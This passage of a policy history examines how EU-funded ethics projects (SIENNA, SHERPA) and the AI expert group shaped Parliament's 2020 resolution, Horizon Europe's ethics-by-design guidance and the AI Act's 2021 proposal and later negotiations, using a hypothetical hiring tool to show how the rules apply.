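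### Requests to Parliament and the Commission

According to SHERPA, the two projects made four main requests in the May reply. They asked the committee to make protection from harm the law's main aim and to define high-risk technologies in a way that took account of unknown and unintended consequences. They also asked for an easy-to-use complaint and redress mechanism, and for lawmakers to encourage ethics by design.

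Rodrigues and colleagues do not describe what SIENNA asked for in June and September. SHERPA's separate replies to both consultations are the best guide to SIENNA's likely position, since Trilateral and the University of Twente worked on both projects. SHERPA's June reply is a weaker guide because the Helsinki Foundation did not contribute to it.

SHERPA responded to the White Paper on 12 June by filling in the Commission's questionnaire, which limited most comments to 500 characters, and two days later it added a document with eight recommendations. In the questionnaire, it disagreed with the Commission's plan to set binding rules only for high-risk uses. It proposed that all AI applications be required to be ethical and protect fundamental rights, with a lighter burden on the less risky ones. It also doubted that the Commission's test for high risk would catch unforeseen harms.

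The Commission asked respondents which uses worried them most. SHERPA named warfare, policing, the courts and AI lie detectors, along with "techno-solutionism", by which it meant using AI to solve the wrong problem. Its example was a system that discourages people from using crumbling public transport when the solution is to repair it. Lawmakers would find this last concern hard to put on a list of high-risk uses, because the software could be accurate, secure and unbiased and still address the wrong problem.

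Most of the institutional proposals are in SHERPA's *Supplemental Feedback to the European Commission on its White Paper* (2020). The Commission had suggested a network of national authorities, and SHERPA replied that this would need a strong central body with legal powers and enough money. It wanted a complaints system with powers of investigation, possibly including the power to stop a technology's development or use. It also proposed "AI protection officers", compulsory in high-risk cases, which were an early version of the ethics officers in its final recommendations. SHERPA advised against the term "citizens" because migrants, refugees and stateless people are especially exposed to AI in border control and policing.

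The Commission published its inception impact assessment on 23 July 2020. It set out four options, from leaving the law as it was to binding rules for every AI application, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). The last option was close to what SHERPA had asked for in June. SHERPA replied on 10 September, the closing date. It asked for a mandatory EU framework, with checks before a system goes on sale and enforcement afterwards. It would accept a voluntary quality label as an addition, provided the label was robust and "not symbolic".

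In December 2020, SIENNA emailed a short policy brief with its own recommendations to the Commission, the Parliament, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the two European data protection bodies. It sent another version to policymakers in 39 countries. In the brief, SIENNA asked for an EU regulatory framework for AI and robotics, and for better protection of vulnerable groups such as the poor, children and minorities. The emails prove that SIENNA contacted these institutions, but not that anyone there read the brief. The Commission had by then been planning legislation for a year, so SIENNA's main request was for something already under way.

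### Parliament's resolution of October 2020

The European Parliament normally cannot propose a law, but it can formally ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission has committed to replying. The legal affairs committee was preparing such a request when SIENNA and SHERPA wrote to it on 22 May. Its rapporteur was Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member from the Socialists and Democrats group. Members had tabled amendments by 29 May, and the committee finished its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) on 8 October. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

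In its resolution *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), the European Parliament called for a comprehensive framework of "ethical principles and legal obligations" for these technologies. It annexed a model regulation to show the Commission what it had in mind. The model regulation can be compared with the four requests the projects had made in May.

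The closest match is on redress. Parliament wanted people to have a right to seek redress for harm from high-risk technologies that broke the rules. But the expert group's ethics guidelines already included redress as part of accountability, and the Commission had raised access to the courts in the White Paper, so the committee could have got the idea without SIENNA or SHERPA. Protection from harm was also one of the expert group's four principles.

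Members of Parliament judged whether a technology was high-risk by its use, its sector and the severity of the harm they could expect, which makes it hard to account for the unknown and unintended consequences that the projects wanted the law to cover. They also confined most duties to high-risk technologies. An amendment of 29 May, published by Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, had proposed this restriction for the whole ethical framework. SHERPA recommended the opposite to the Commission two weeks later.

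Much of the resolution's structure predated the projects' comments. The excerpt in Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission* has a section on "human-centric and human-made" AI, a heading that Parliament kept in October. In its opening paragraph, the rapporteur asked that AI "always respect human agency and oversight", using the exact name of the first of the expert group's seven requirements. Another amendment on Parltrack shows that the draft also included a European agency for AI, which the amendment's sponsor wanted to replace with the Commission. SHERPA was still studying whether such an agency was feasible, so Parliament's version cannot have come from SHERPA's finished proposal.

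The projects therefore had contact with the committee, but the resemblance between their requests and the resolution is too general to be strong evidence that they influenced it. The resolution's borrowed wording suggests that the expert group was the source.

The background work for the resolution did cite SIENNA. Evas, who worked for the Parliament's research service, wrote *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) to accompany the committee's report. The study estimated what the EU would gain from acting together on AI ethics instead of leaving it to each country. To describe the existing law, Evas reproduced a table from SIENNA's 2019 legal analysis, which sorts the issues into nine areas, including discrimination, liability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers, and lists the EU laws relevant to each. Only one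 area, whether an AI system could itself be a legal person, has the entry "Not covered".

This is firm evidence for the second level of influence, since a Parliament document names the project and uses its work. But Evas cited SIENNA for its description of current law, not its recommendations, and explained that the study did not focus on what the ethics rules should contain. The study's main finding was an economic gain of up to €294.9 billion in extra output and 4.6 million extra jobs by 2030, figures that Evas calls indicative. The table alone is also weak support for a new law, because a reader who saw that existing legislation already touched eight of the nine areas could have concluded that no new law was needed.

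Rodrigues and colleagues list 22 publications that cite or use SIENNA's work. Only one, Evas's study, is from an EU institution. Most of the others are academic, and two are SHERPA reports with Rodrigues as first author.

### Advice against "trustworthiness"

In July 2020 SIENNA commented on the first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which an expert group had written that spring, according to UNESCO (2020). SIENNA advised UNESCO not to use the term "trustworthiness". It also asked for stronger language on human rights, for a principle of doing no harm, and for a recommendation on redress.

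Rodrigues and colleagues compared the next draft with this advice and found many of their suggestions in it. Trustworthiness no longer had its own section as a value, "do no harm" was now the first principle, and UNESCO had added a recommendation on redress. These changes came after the advice, but SIENNA was one of many organisations that gave advice, and others may well have asked for the same changes. According to UNESCO, the consultation drew more than 800 online responses and, with the regional meetings and workshops, over 50,000 comments.

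A month earlier, SHERPA had given the Commission similar advice in its reply to the White Paper. It recommended caution with the word "trust", which it considered a poor basis for regulation because developers and ethicists mean very different things by it. It added that protecting human rights should be a priority in itself and "not only a means to create trustworthy AI". Metzinger had already attacked the term as a member of the expert group.

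The EU kept the word in the first article of the AI Act, which lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. Timing was probably one reason. UNESCO was revising a first draft, while the Commission had been using the expert group's vocabulary since 2019 and had put "trust" in the White Paper's title. Accepting SHERPA's advice would have meant renaming a policy that officials had already announced.

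### Meetings, interviews and an event in Parliament

SHERPA also approached policymakers directly. CORDIS lists 21 advocacy activities, which matches the total of ten interviews published on YouTube, nine bilateral meetings and two in-person events held before the pandemic. The interviews and meetings reached 22 policymakers, and the two events had 39 attendees in total.

SHERPA's nine meetings involved national research bodies, member states, the Parliament, the Commission and the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups in EU lawmaking. Within the Commission, SHERPA spoke to directors, advisers and heads of unit in two departments, including DG Connect, which was responsible for the law. This is the best evidence that a funded project had contact with that department. CORDIS does not list the officials' names or the dates and subjects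 of the meetings, so it is unclear whether any of the officials worked on the proposal or whether SHERPA met them while they could still change it.

The interviews are weaker evidence that the project advised lawmakers, because the politician does most of the talking. They could still have made members of Parliament aware of the project. According to CORDIS, several of those interviewed sat on Parliament's special committee on AI or its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The timing was poor for influencing the first draft of the law. SHERPA's blog published four interviews with members in February 2021 and three more on 27 April, six days after the Commission published its proposal. One of the April interviews was with García del Blanco, whose resolution Parliament had adopted six months earlier. SHERPA may have recorded the interviews some time before posting them.

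SIENNA had fewer formal meetings, but Commission representatives and a member of the European Parliament took part in its workshop on AI strategy in September 2020. It also sent its legal analysis to the expert group and held a feedback meeting whose participants included the group's coordinator, Charlotte Stix.

On 23 March 2021, four weeks before the Commission published its proposal, SIENNA, SHERPA and PANELFIT held a joint online conference with STOA. The year before, SHERPA had suggested a joint final event, and its coordinator, Bernd Stahl, led the organising committee. The speakers included Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner responsible for research, Despina Spanou, who ran the office of a Commission vice-president, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 people registered, but only 230 to 280 took part and another 70 watched the live stream, according to *Final report on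 communications* (Fernow and Holm, 2021).

SHERPA, PANELFIT and SIENNA each organised a panel. SHERPA's covered the unsolved ethical, social and legal problems of AI, and PANELFIT's covered ways to spot and reduce the risks of new technologies early. SIENNA called its panel "Beyond AI" because it also covered other technologies, such as human enhancement. According to SHERPA, Members of Parliament sat on all three. Speakers mostly agreed that the EU needed a common approach and strong protection of fundamental rights, which was already the official position of the Commission and the Parliament.

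The conference came too late to change the proposal much. Officials could still have changed some wording in the remaining four weeks, but they had chosen between the main options long before. The conference was better timed to influence the members of Parliament on its panels, who would spend the next two years amending the text. Rodrigues and colleagues report that more people viewed and downloaded SIENNA's reports after the conference.

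### Reasons to read project reports with care

Nearly all of this information comes from the projects themselves, which had reason to present it favourably because they were reporting to their funder and the partners hoped to win further grants. Fernow and Holm include "demonstrate the success of the SIENNA project" among the aims of its communications plan. They also measure success largely by counting publications, webinars, page views and Twitter engagements. SHERPA's CORDIS summary states that the project achieved its aim of giving decision-makers advice they could act on, and cites the number of activities as evidence.

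The counts and dates are probably accurate, because the Commission could check them and there was little to gain from inventing a meeting. But the counts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Rodrigues and colleagues had the same incentive to point out where an institution had followed SIENNA's advice. They did so for UNESCO and for UNICEF, whose summary of responses reflected three of SIENNA's points. They added no such note to the three submissions on EU legislation, although they last revised their report in June 2021, after both Parliament's resolution and the Commission's proposal. They may not have had time to compare the texts, but if the proposal had clearly contained one of SIENNA's ideas, they would have had reason to mention it. SHERPA published its own comparison of the draft law with its recommendations, also in June 2021.

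### Ethics by design in Horizon Europe

The projects had much more success with the Commission's research officials. In November 2019 those officials invited SIENNA and SHERPA to run a workshop for staff from the EU's research funding schemes, according to SHERPA. The researchers presented ethics by design, ethical issues, public attitudes and options for regulation, and participants applied the ideas to a case from their own work. SHERPA also mentions a first training session for about 80 Commission project and policy officers in December 2019, which may be the same event.

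In its recommendation to research officials, SHERPA warned that researchers on EU programmes lacked awareness of AI ethics and had little guidance, so the EU could end up funding projects that damaged human rights. It proposed training, questions on the application form, and rules for everyone who develops or uses AI in research, including, for example, a biologist who sorts images with it.

The officials adopted much of this. SIENNA contributed to the ethics self-assessment that all applicants to Horizon Europe complete, and the Commission's research department asked Dainow and Brey to write its guidance on ethics by design. Rodrigues and colleagues describe the guidance as the recommended framework for projects that develop or use AI. On 4 March 2021 SIENNA trained Commission staff in the method, and the next day it trained the outside experts who help the Commission with ethics reviews.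 Someone who knows the method can therefore read an applicant's answers, whereas nobody outside an organisation has to read its answers to ALTAI.

This adoption is the strongest evidence of influence in the projects' record. It is supported by more than the projects' own claims, because the guidance exists and SIENNA's researchers wrote it. It also reaches the fourth level, at least for the content, because the document would have been different without SIENNA. Officials might still have issued some guidance on AI ethics, since the expert group had also asked for ethical conditions on Horizon Europe grants.

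Getting ethics by design into the Commission's guidance for research applicants was easier than influencing a law because the officials had asked for the advice and controlled the application form, and companies had little reason to lobby against it. Ethics by design also remains a recommendation, so the Commission gave up little by adopting it. Its adoption does not show whether it has changed how funded teams build their systems, and both SIENNA and SHERPA had ended before most Horizon Europe projects began.

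The projects also shaped the next round of publicly funded research. In a 2021 call for proposals on bias in AI, the Commission referred to the results of SIENNA, SHERPA, PANELFIT and their successor TechEthos. Trilateral planned to join a bid.

The AI Act largely exempts research. Under Article 2, it does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, but this second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Lawmakers added both exemptions while negotiating the Commission's 2021 proposal. When SIENNA trained the research officials in March 2021, nobody could know that its guidance and the law would mostly cover different stages of a system's life.

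Suppose a university team uses a Horizon Europe grant to build software that ranks job applicants. While the team works in its laboratory with old application files, the Act does not apply, but the team has to complete the ethics self-assessment and is advised to follow ethics by design. If the team tries the software on real applicants at a company, it can no longer rely on the exemption for research before sale. If a company later sells the software, that company must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but has no obligation to follow ethics by design. The team's records of where its data came from and how it checked the data could help the company show that it complies.

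In Recital 25, lawmakers wrote that researchers should always follow recognised ethical and professional standards. SIENNA's method could be one of those standards, but the recital does not name it.

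## The 2021 proposal: which requirements became duties

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It gave its reasons in an explanatory memorandum and, at greater length, in an impact assessment by its staff. These two documents are the best official record of how the drafters thought the expert group had influenced the proposal.

### What the Commission said it had taken

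The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same binding rules plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, and binding rules for all AI. Commission staff preferred binding rules for high-risk systems plus voluntary codes for other AI. SHERPA had asked for something closer to binding rules for all AI.

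High-risk systems would have to meet five requirements:

- data governance and data quality;
- traceability and documentation;
- transparency and provision of information;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and security.

The Commission wrote that these requirements were "derived from" the expert group's ethics guidelines, which organisations had piloted in 2019. In the White Paper it had claimed only to be "taking into account" the guidelines. The drafters' own account of where their list came from is better evidence than a resemblance between two texts, but the Commission also had reason to present the list as the product of long preparation.

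The pilot adds little support because it tested whether organisations could use the questionnaire, not whether the requirements prevent harm. The European Commission also wrote that these organisations had tested ALTAI, but they had tested an earlier version.

More than 1,215 people and organisations had answered the consultation on the White Paper, SHERPA and SIENNA among them. Between 83% and 89% of respondents rated each of the five requirements as important or very important. The Commission had asked people about its own headings, so these ratings show support for the requirements but not where they came from. The item with the most support, at 91%, was clear rules on safety and liability, but the Commission left liability to a separate law.

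Respondents were less united on limiting the duties to high-risk systems; 42.5% supported the limit and 30.6% doubted it. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities agreed with the limit, while citizens and civil society were more likely to oppose it. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. The expert group had written its seven requirements for all AI, but by that estimate they would remain almost entirely voluntary for at least 85% of applications.

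Andrea Renda, a former member of the expert group who had helped lead the revision of ALTAI, worked on the evidence for the proposal. He led the contractors DG Connect hired to study the risks of AI and the cost of the new rules. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) calculates, among other things, what each of the five requirements would cost a company. Renda's role is firm evidence of contact after the group's mandate ended, but it does not show that he chose the requirements. All five were already in the White Paper, and the study took that list as its starting point.

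In the opening pages of its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission emphasised politics more than ethics. It presented the proposal as fulfilling von der Leyen's promise and responding to requests from the European Council and Parliament, including Parliament's resolution of October 2020. It described the rules as the "minimum necessary requirements" for dealing with the risks of AI.

### The seven requirements and the draft duties

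The draft placed most of the duties on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, to sell it or use it under its own name. It also set duties for "users", meaning organisations that use a system, such as an employer or a police force, not the people it makes decisions about.

| Requirement in the ethics guidelines | Binding in the 2021 proposal | Narrowed or left out |
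|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that lets people oversee the system | Few duties for the organisation using it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data | Privacy, left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Technical documentation, logs, instructions for users; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Explanations for the people affected |
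| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative data, checks for bias | Diversity and accessibility, left to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement | Left to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Documentation, checks before sale, supervision by authorities | Redress, left to other laws |

Human oversight became a binding requirement, but it mostly concerned how systems were designed. The technology law specialists Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that an organisation using a system only had to follow the provider's instructions on oversight. It would not be liable for doing little if the instructions required little. An earlier draft, leaked after January 2021, had required that the staff overseeing a system be able to reject its output "without any reason to fear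 negative consequences". The published draft instead left organisations free to arrange oversight with their own staff and resources.

The proposal turned almost all of the requirement for technical robustness and safety into duties, probably because engineers already had ways of testing for both. Providers would have to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect it against attacks, including attempts to manipulate it with misleading data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that nothing in the proposal explicitly covered models that leak personal data from their training material.

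The Commission split the third requirement, leaving out privacy because data protection law already covered it. Its rules on data, however, were stricter than anything in the White Paper. Training data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In a recital, the Commission softened this by asking only that data meet the standard well enough for the system's purpose. The proposal also allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Data protection law otherwise restricts such processing, which makes it hard to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently.

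Under the proposal, different groups received different amounts of information. Supervisory authorities could see the full technical documentation, and organisations using a system received instructions and information about its accuracy. The public could consult an EU database of high-risk systems, which left out systems built into products. People affected by a decision received much less, although explaining a system's decisions had been a central part of transparency in the ethics guidelines. The European Commission had considered a duty to inform people about fully automated decisions but dropped it because data protection law already had one.

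On fairness, the Commission wrote that it had put non-discrimination into practice through the data requirements. These address biased data, an important cause of discrimination, but a system can also be unfair because of the objective its developers chose or the way an organisation uses it. SIENNA's guidance for research applicants, by Dainow and Brey, was broader because it included a separate requirement to reduce unfair effects that do not come from biased data.

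Only societal and environmental well-being had no binding requirement. The Commission called it an "aspirational" principle, too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into practice. That description is fair for a duty to support democracy but less convincing for the environment, because the expert group had already asked about energy use and carbon emissions in ALTAI, and both can be measured. The Commission also accepted vague wording elsewhere, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and left the details to technical standards. It linked the law to this requirement only in a footnote, where it wrote that the database of high-risk systems would contribute to societal well-being.

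Industry associations could include environmental effects, accessibility or ethical impact assessments in the voluntary codes. The Commission would neither approve nor enforce the codes, though a company that falsely claimed to follow one could be guilty of an unfair commercial practice. Staff had also considered keeping the White Paper's voluntary quality label, and suggested that companies might assess themselves for it using ALTAI, the expert group's questionnaire. This would have been the questionnaire's most obvious official use, but staff rejected the label as too costly for small companies and too easy to confuse with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

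Accountability became largely a duty to keep records that an authority could inspect. The Commission left redress to existing law and a planned law on liability. It also rejected a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the expert group had made the first step in ALTAI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had recommended such assessments. The Commission replied that organisations would normally have to do a data protection impact assessment, which could be interpreted broadly enough to cover other rights. Covering those rights depended on organisations choosing the broad interpretation, and lawmakers later added a separate assessment.

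### The hiring tool under the draft law

The hiring tool that shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women would have been legal under the proposal, which listed recruitment as a high-risk use. If the company had bought the tool, the supplier would have been the provider and the company would have been the user. If the company had built the tool for itself, it would have had the duties of both.

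The risk management requirement obliges the supplier to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unfair rejection of women is clearly foreseeable, but the Commission set no numerical threshold, so the ratio of 0.6 between the women's and men's shortlisting rates does not in itself break a rule. The supplier makes the first judgment, as the company did under ALTAI.

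The supplier has to check that its training data are representative and examine them for possible bias. These checks might reveal that the tool learned from a record of mostly male hires. The final Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is more explicit and mentions bias likely to "lead to discrimination". The supplier would need the special permission for sensitive data to compare ethnic groups but not to compare men with women, because sex is not one of the protected categories in data protection law.

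**Documentation and accuracy.** The supplier has to document how well the tool performs for particular groups, but this might not reveal that women are less likely to be shortlisted. Suppose again that 400 of the 1,000 men and 240 of the 1,000 women are qualified, and that the tool shortlists half of each qualified group and nobody else. It is right about 80% of the men (200 shortlisted and 600 unqualified men rejected) and 88% of the women (120 shortlisted and 760 unqualified women rejected). The documentation would show higher accuracy for women, although the tool shortlists 12% of them and 20% of the men.

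Under the proposal, the company using the recruitment tool receives instructions and accuracy figures, but has no right to the full technical documentation. The tool keeps logs so that someone can later trace what it did. The supplier has to make human oversight possible, but the company can leave all 1,680 rejected applications unread if the supplier's instructions don't tell recruiters to look at any of them.

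The supplier would then check its own compliance, attach the CE mark and register the tool in the EU database. An authority could later demand the documentation, relevant data and source code. It could also order changes, fine the supplier or take the tool off the market. These powers are the main advance on the ALTAI questionnaire, under which only the supplier would have known about the ratio and nobody could have forced it to act.

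A rejected job applicant would have gained less from the draft, which gave her no new right to complain or to receive an explanation. She could have looked up the tool in the database, but only if she knew which one the employer had bought.

### Red lines and prohibited practices

The White Paper had contained no new bans. In 2021 the Commission proposed prohibiting four practices, and wrote in the impact assessment that bans would set "clear red lines", the term that the expert group had dropped in 2018. The table compares the proposal with the subjects that Klöver and Fanta reported were on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

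| Red line drafted in 2018 | Proposal in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Ban on "trustworthiness" scores by or for public authorities, if they lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Ban on live use by police in public places, with three exceptions |
| AI that conceals that it is AI | No ban; a duty to tell people unless it is obvious |
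| Autonomous weapons | No rule, because the law excluded military AI |

The exceptions allowed the use of facial recognition to find particular victims (such as missing children), prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and pursue people suspected of serious crimes. A judge or independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency approval could come after the use had begun.

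The two remaining bans covered manipulation, which was not among the reported red lines. One applied to techniques that influence people without their awareness, and the other to systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The Commission cited recommendations from the Council of Europe and UNICEF for these bans.

The European Commission named three sources for its prohibition of social scoring: the expert group's policy recommendations of June 2019, an open letter from more than 60 campaign organisations, and a report by the European Parliament. Judging by the dates, the expert group is the most likely influence. On 18 November 2020, Commission staff sent a first version of the impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks such documents. That version had four prohibited practices, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory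 Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The open letter and Parliament's report both date from January 2021. So if scoring was one of the original four, the expert group's recommendation was the only one of the three that the drafters could have read before choosing it. Campaigners may have made the same request earlier.

The Board's opinion is also a reason to treat the citation with caution. The Board rejected the first version and asked for a "firm justification" of the four prohibitions, then approved the revised version that staff resubmitted on 23 February 2021. Staff may therefore have added the sources to defend a decision they had already made.

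The wording is weaker evidence of the expert group's influence than the dates are. The group had wanted a ban on mass scoring of people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity", as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, and the Commission's test has a different structure. The test is also much weaker than the statement in the group's December 2018 draft that governments should never systematically score citizens. Under the proposal, a government could score its citizens if it used the scores proportionately and in the right context. Private companies, including those that control essential services such as telecommunications, could also score citizens.

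Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the other bans would change little. The ban on facial recognition did not cover searches of recorded footage, use by anyone other than the police, or sales of the technology to foreign governments. The bans on manipulation covered only intentional distortion of behaviour that was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In briefings, the Commission gave the examples of an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers working too long and a talking doll that encourages a child to do dangerous things. Consumer law already prohibited much of what these bans covered.

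Campaigners had asked the Commission to ban predictive policing and the use of AI to allocate social benefits. The Commission declined because it thought these uses could be beneficial if they met the requirements for high-risk systems.

### SHERPA's comparison

SHERPA's *European Commission's proposed Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* compared the proposal with the project's own recommendations. The researchers found many of their ideas in the Commission's text, including bans on some applications, mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and a central European body. They did not claim that the Commission had taken these ideas from them. That would have been hard to show, because the requirements were in the White Paper of February 2020 and the expert group had recommended a ban on mass scoring in 2019.

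The Commission's plan for a central body matched SHERPA's less closely. The Commission proposed a board of national authorities, while SHERPA recommended an independent agency with permanent places for outside groups.

The Commission's proposal left out SHERPA's more distinctive ideas. The project's researchers suggested that the Commission could still add ethics officers and SHERPA's recommendations on impact assessments to the mandatory requirements. They regretted that people whose rights an AI system had violated would have no complaints procedure. SHERPA and SIENNA had jointly asked Parliament's legal affairs committee for one in May 2020. The researchers also thought the division by risk was too close to binary, since nearly all the duties applied only to high-risk systems, and they wanted more precise wording so that developers could tell what the law required.

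This comparison is more useful than SHERPA's list of meetings because it shows which of the project's ideas the Commission left out. The Commission's proposal omitted the ideas particular to SHERPA, such as ethics officers, and the ideas it did share with SHERPA were also shared with the expert group.

### The product safety explanation

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product safety laws. This offers another explanation for much of the proposal, although they were not trying to measure the expert group's influence. The approach dates from 1985 and applies to products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Lawmakers set general requirements, and standards organisations work out the technical details. The manufacturer then checks its own product, adds the CE mark and can sell it throughout the EU. Authorities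 inspect products already on the market.

The draft AI Act worked like product law, which uses risk management, quality management, technical documentation, the CE mark and market surveillance. Many companies already had quality management systems. This approach assumes that manufacturers know their products best. A public authority assesses medicines before they go on sale, but under the draft, almost every provider of a stand-alone high-risk system could do its own assessment. Remote biometric identification systems needed an outside check, but only until suitable standards existed.

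The Commission agreed with much of this account, since its staff described the planned law as legislation of the product safety type. They had considered limiting product-style checks, like those for lifts, to systems with safety risks and using different rules for systems that threaten fundamental rights, such as hiring tools. They rejected this split because the organisations using AI already had to respect those rights, while the companies developing it had fewer obligations.

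The EU's powers also favoured this approach. The proposal rested mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market. According to the first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, the law's purpose is "to improve the functioning of the internal market". Rules on what a company must do before selling a product fit this purpose easily.

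Product law explains well who has the duties, when they apply and how companies prove that they have met them, but it explains poorly what subjects the duties cover. The 2008 decision is a template for procedures and contains nothing about human oversight or training data. The expert group's guidelines are a better source for those subjects. Combining the guidelines with product law changed some of the ideas. For example, data protection law connects human oversight with human dignity, whereas the draft treated it as a way to reduce risks from a product. The expert group had also asked developers to consult the people their systems affect, but product law mainly concerns manufacturers, buyers and inspectors, and has no obvious place for affected people such as rejected job applicants.

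The proposal also moved important decisions to technical bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected "the real rule-making" to take place in CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations that the draft did not name. Consumer groups often lack the money and expertise to help write standards. Parliament cannot veto the standards, including those that determine how a company tests for bias.

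### "Trustworthy" as a legal idea

The expert group had defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but left the lawful part to others. In August 2021, a group at the University of Birmingham addressed that part in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021). They interpreted the proposal as the Commission's attempt to fill the gap. Smuha had coordinated the expert group, and co-author Karen Yeung had been a member.

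They argued that obeying whatever laws happen to exist cannot make AI trustworthy, because the laws may be inadequate. "Legally trustworthy" AI requires laws that do three things:

- assign responsibility for harm properly and protect fundamental rights;
- provide effective enforcement, so that the rule of law is more than a promise;
- support democracy through transparency and public participation.

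The AI systems themselves must not undermine these values either.

Smuha and colleagues welcomed the binding rules, the bans and the database, but concluded that the proposal failed on all three counts. It gave providers too much discretion, including over how much remaining risk was acceptable. It gave people affected by AI no right to contest its use or seek redress, and the public no say in changes to the list of high-risk systems. With the hiring tool, for example, the supplier decides whether the gap between men and women is acceptable, and the women the tool rejects have no part in the decision.

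Their standard is demanding, and they acknowledged that the treaty article behind the proposal might not allow every change they wanted. But the standard was not new. The expert group had based its guidelines on fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and in 2019 had called for regulation that respected all three.

Three Oxford researchers, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argued that the EU had confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The AI Act in effect treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptably low. After reviewing research on trust in public bodies' use of AI, they found this idea of trust too simple and doubted that the law would make citizens trust AI. People might distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one.

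SHERPA warned the Commission in 2020 that "trust" was a poor basis for regulation. The Commission kept the word but built the duties around risk. Risk is a good basis for the duties because inspectors can check a risk assessment but cannot measure whether a system deserves trust. That does not justify calling a system that meets the duties trustworthy, however. A hiring tool could pass every check in the draft and still leave a job applicant with little idea of how it treated her application.

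## Negotiating the law, 2021–2024

The European Parliament and the Council spent three years changing the Commission's proposal. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. After the provisional deal that December, Parliament endorsed the final text in March 2024, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

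The expert group and the three funded projects had all finished before Parliament voted, but MEPs revived several ideas that the Commission had rejected or weakened.

### General principles for all AI

In 2021 the Commission turned most of the expert group's seven requirements into duties, but only for high-risk systems. Parliament wanted the principles behind them to cover all AI. Its amendments, published beside the Commission's wording in European Parliament (2024), added an Article 4a under which everyone the law covered "shall make their best efforts" to follow six general principles. These are the first six of the group's seven requirements, in the same order, each with a one-sentence definition.

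The amendments omit accountability, the seventh, without explanation. This may be because accountability concerns who answers for a system more than how it works, and other parts of the law already dealt with supervision and fines.

The article was weaker than its title, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", suggests. Providers of high-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the requirements for those systems. For other AI, Parliament wrote that organisations could apply the principles through standards or voluntary codes "without creating new obligations". A company with a film recommendation system would therefore have had to try to be fair, but an authority would have struggled to prove a breach.

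The stronger part concerned technical standards. The Commission would have had to include the principles in its requests to the standards organisations, and those organisations would have had to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" for high-risk systems. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so this could have affected how companies test their systems.

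The negotiators deleted Parliament's article and moved its principles to the preamble. In *Recital 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lawmakers only encourage standards organisations to take the principles into account. They attribute the definitions to the expert group's guidelines, but the wording matches Parliament's article almost word for word. Two inconsistencies reveal the copying. Lawmakers list "societal and environmental well-being" among the seven principles, as the group did, but then define "social and environmental well-being", the phrase in Parliament's article. They also name accountability without defining it, and Parliament's article had no definition of it.

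Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, also draws on the principles. The AI Office and national governments must help organisations to draw up these codes, which can include elements of the EU's ethics guidelines, written by the expert group. The codes can also cover energy use, AI literacy, the diversity of development teams and effects on vulnerable people. The Commission had already proposed voluntary codes in 2021, but the reference to the guidelines was added later.

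Recital 27 is very strong evidence of the expert group's influence, because lawmakers cited the group and used its list. It even reaches the fourth level of influence, since a recital about the guidelines could not exist without them. But the law would place the same duties on companies without this recital.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

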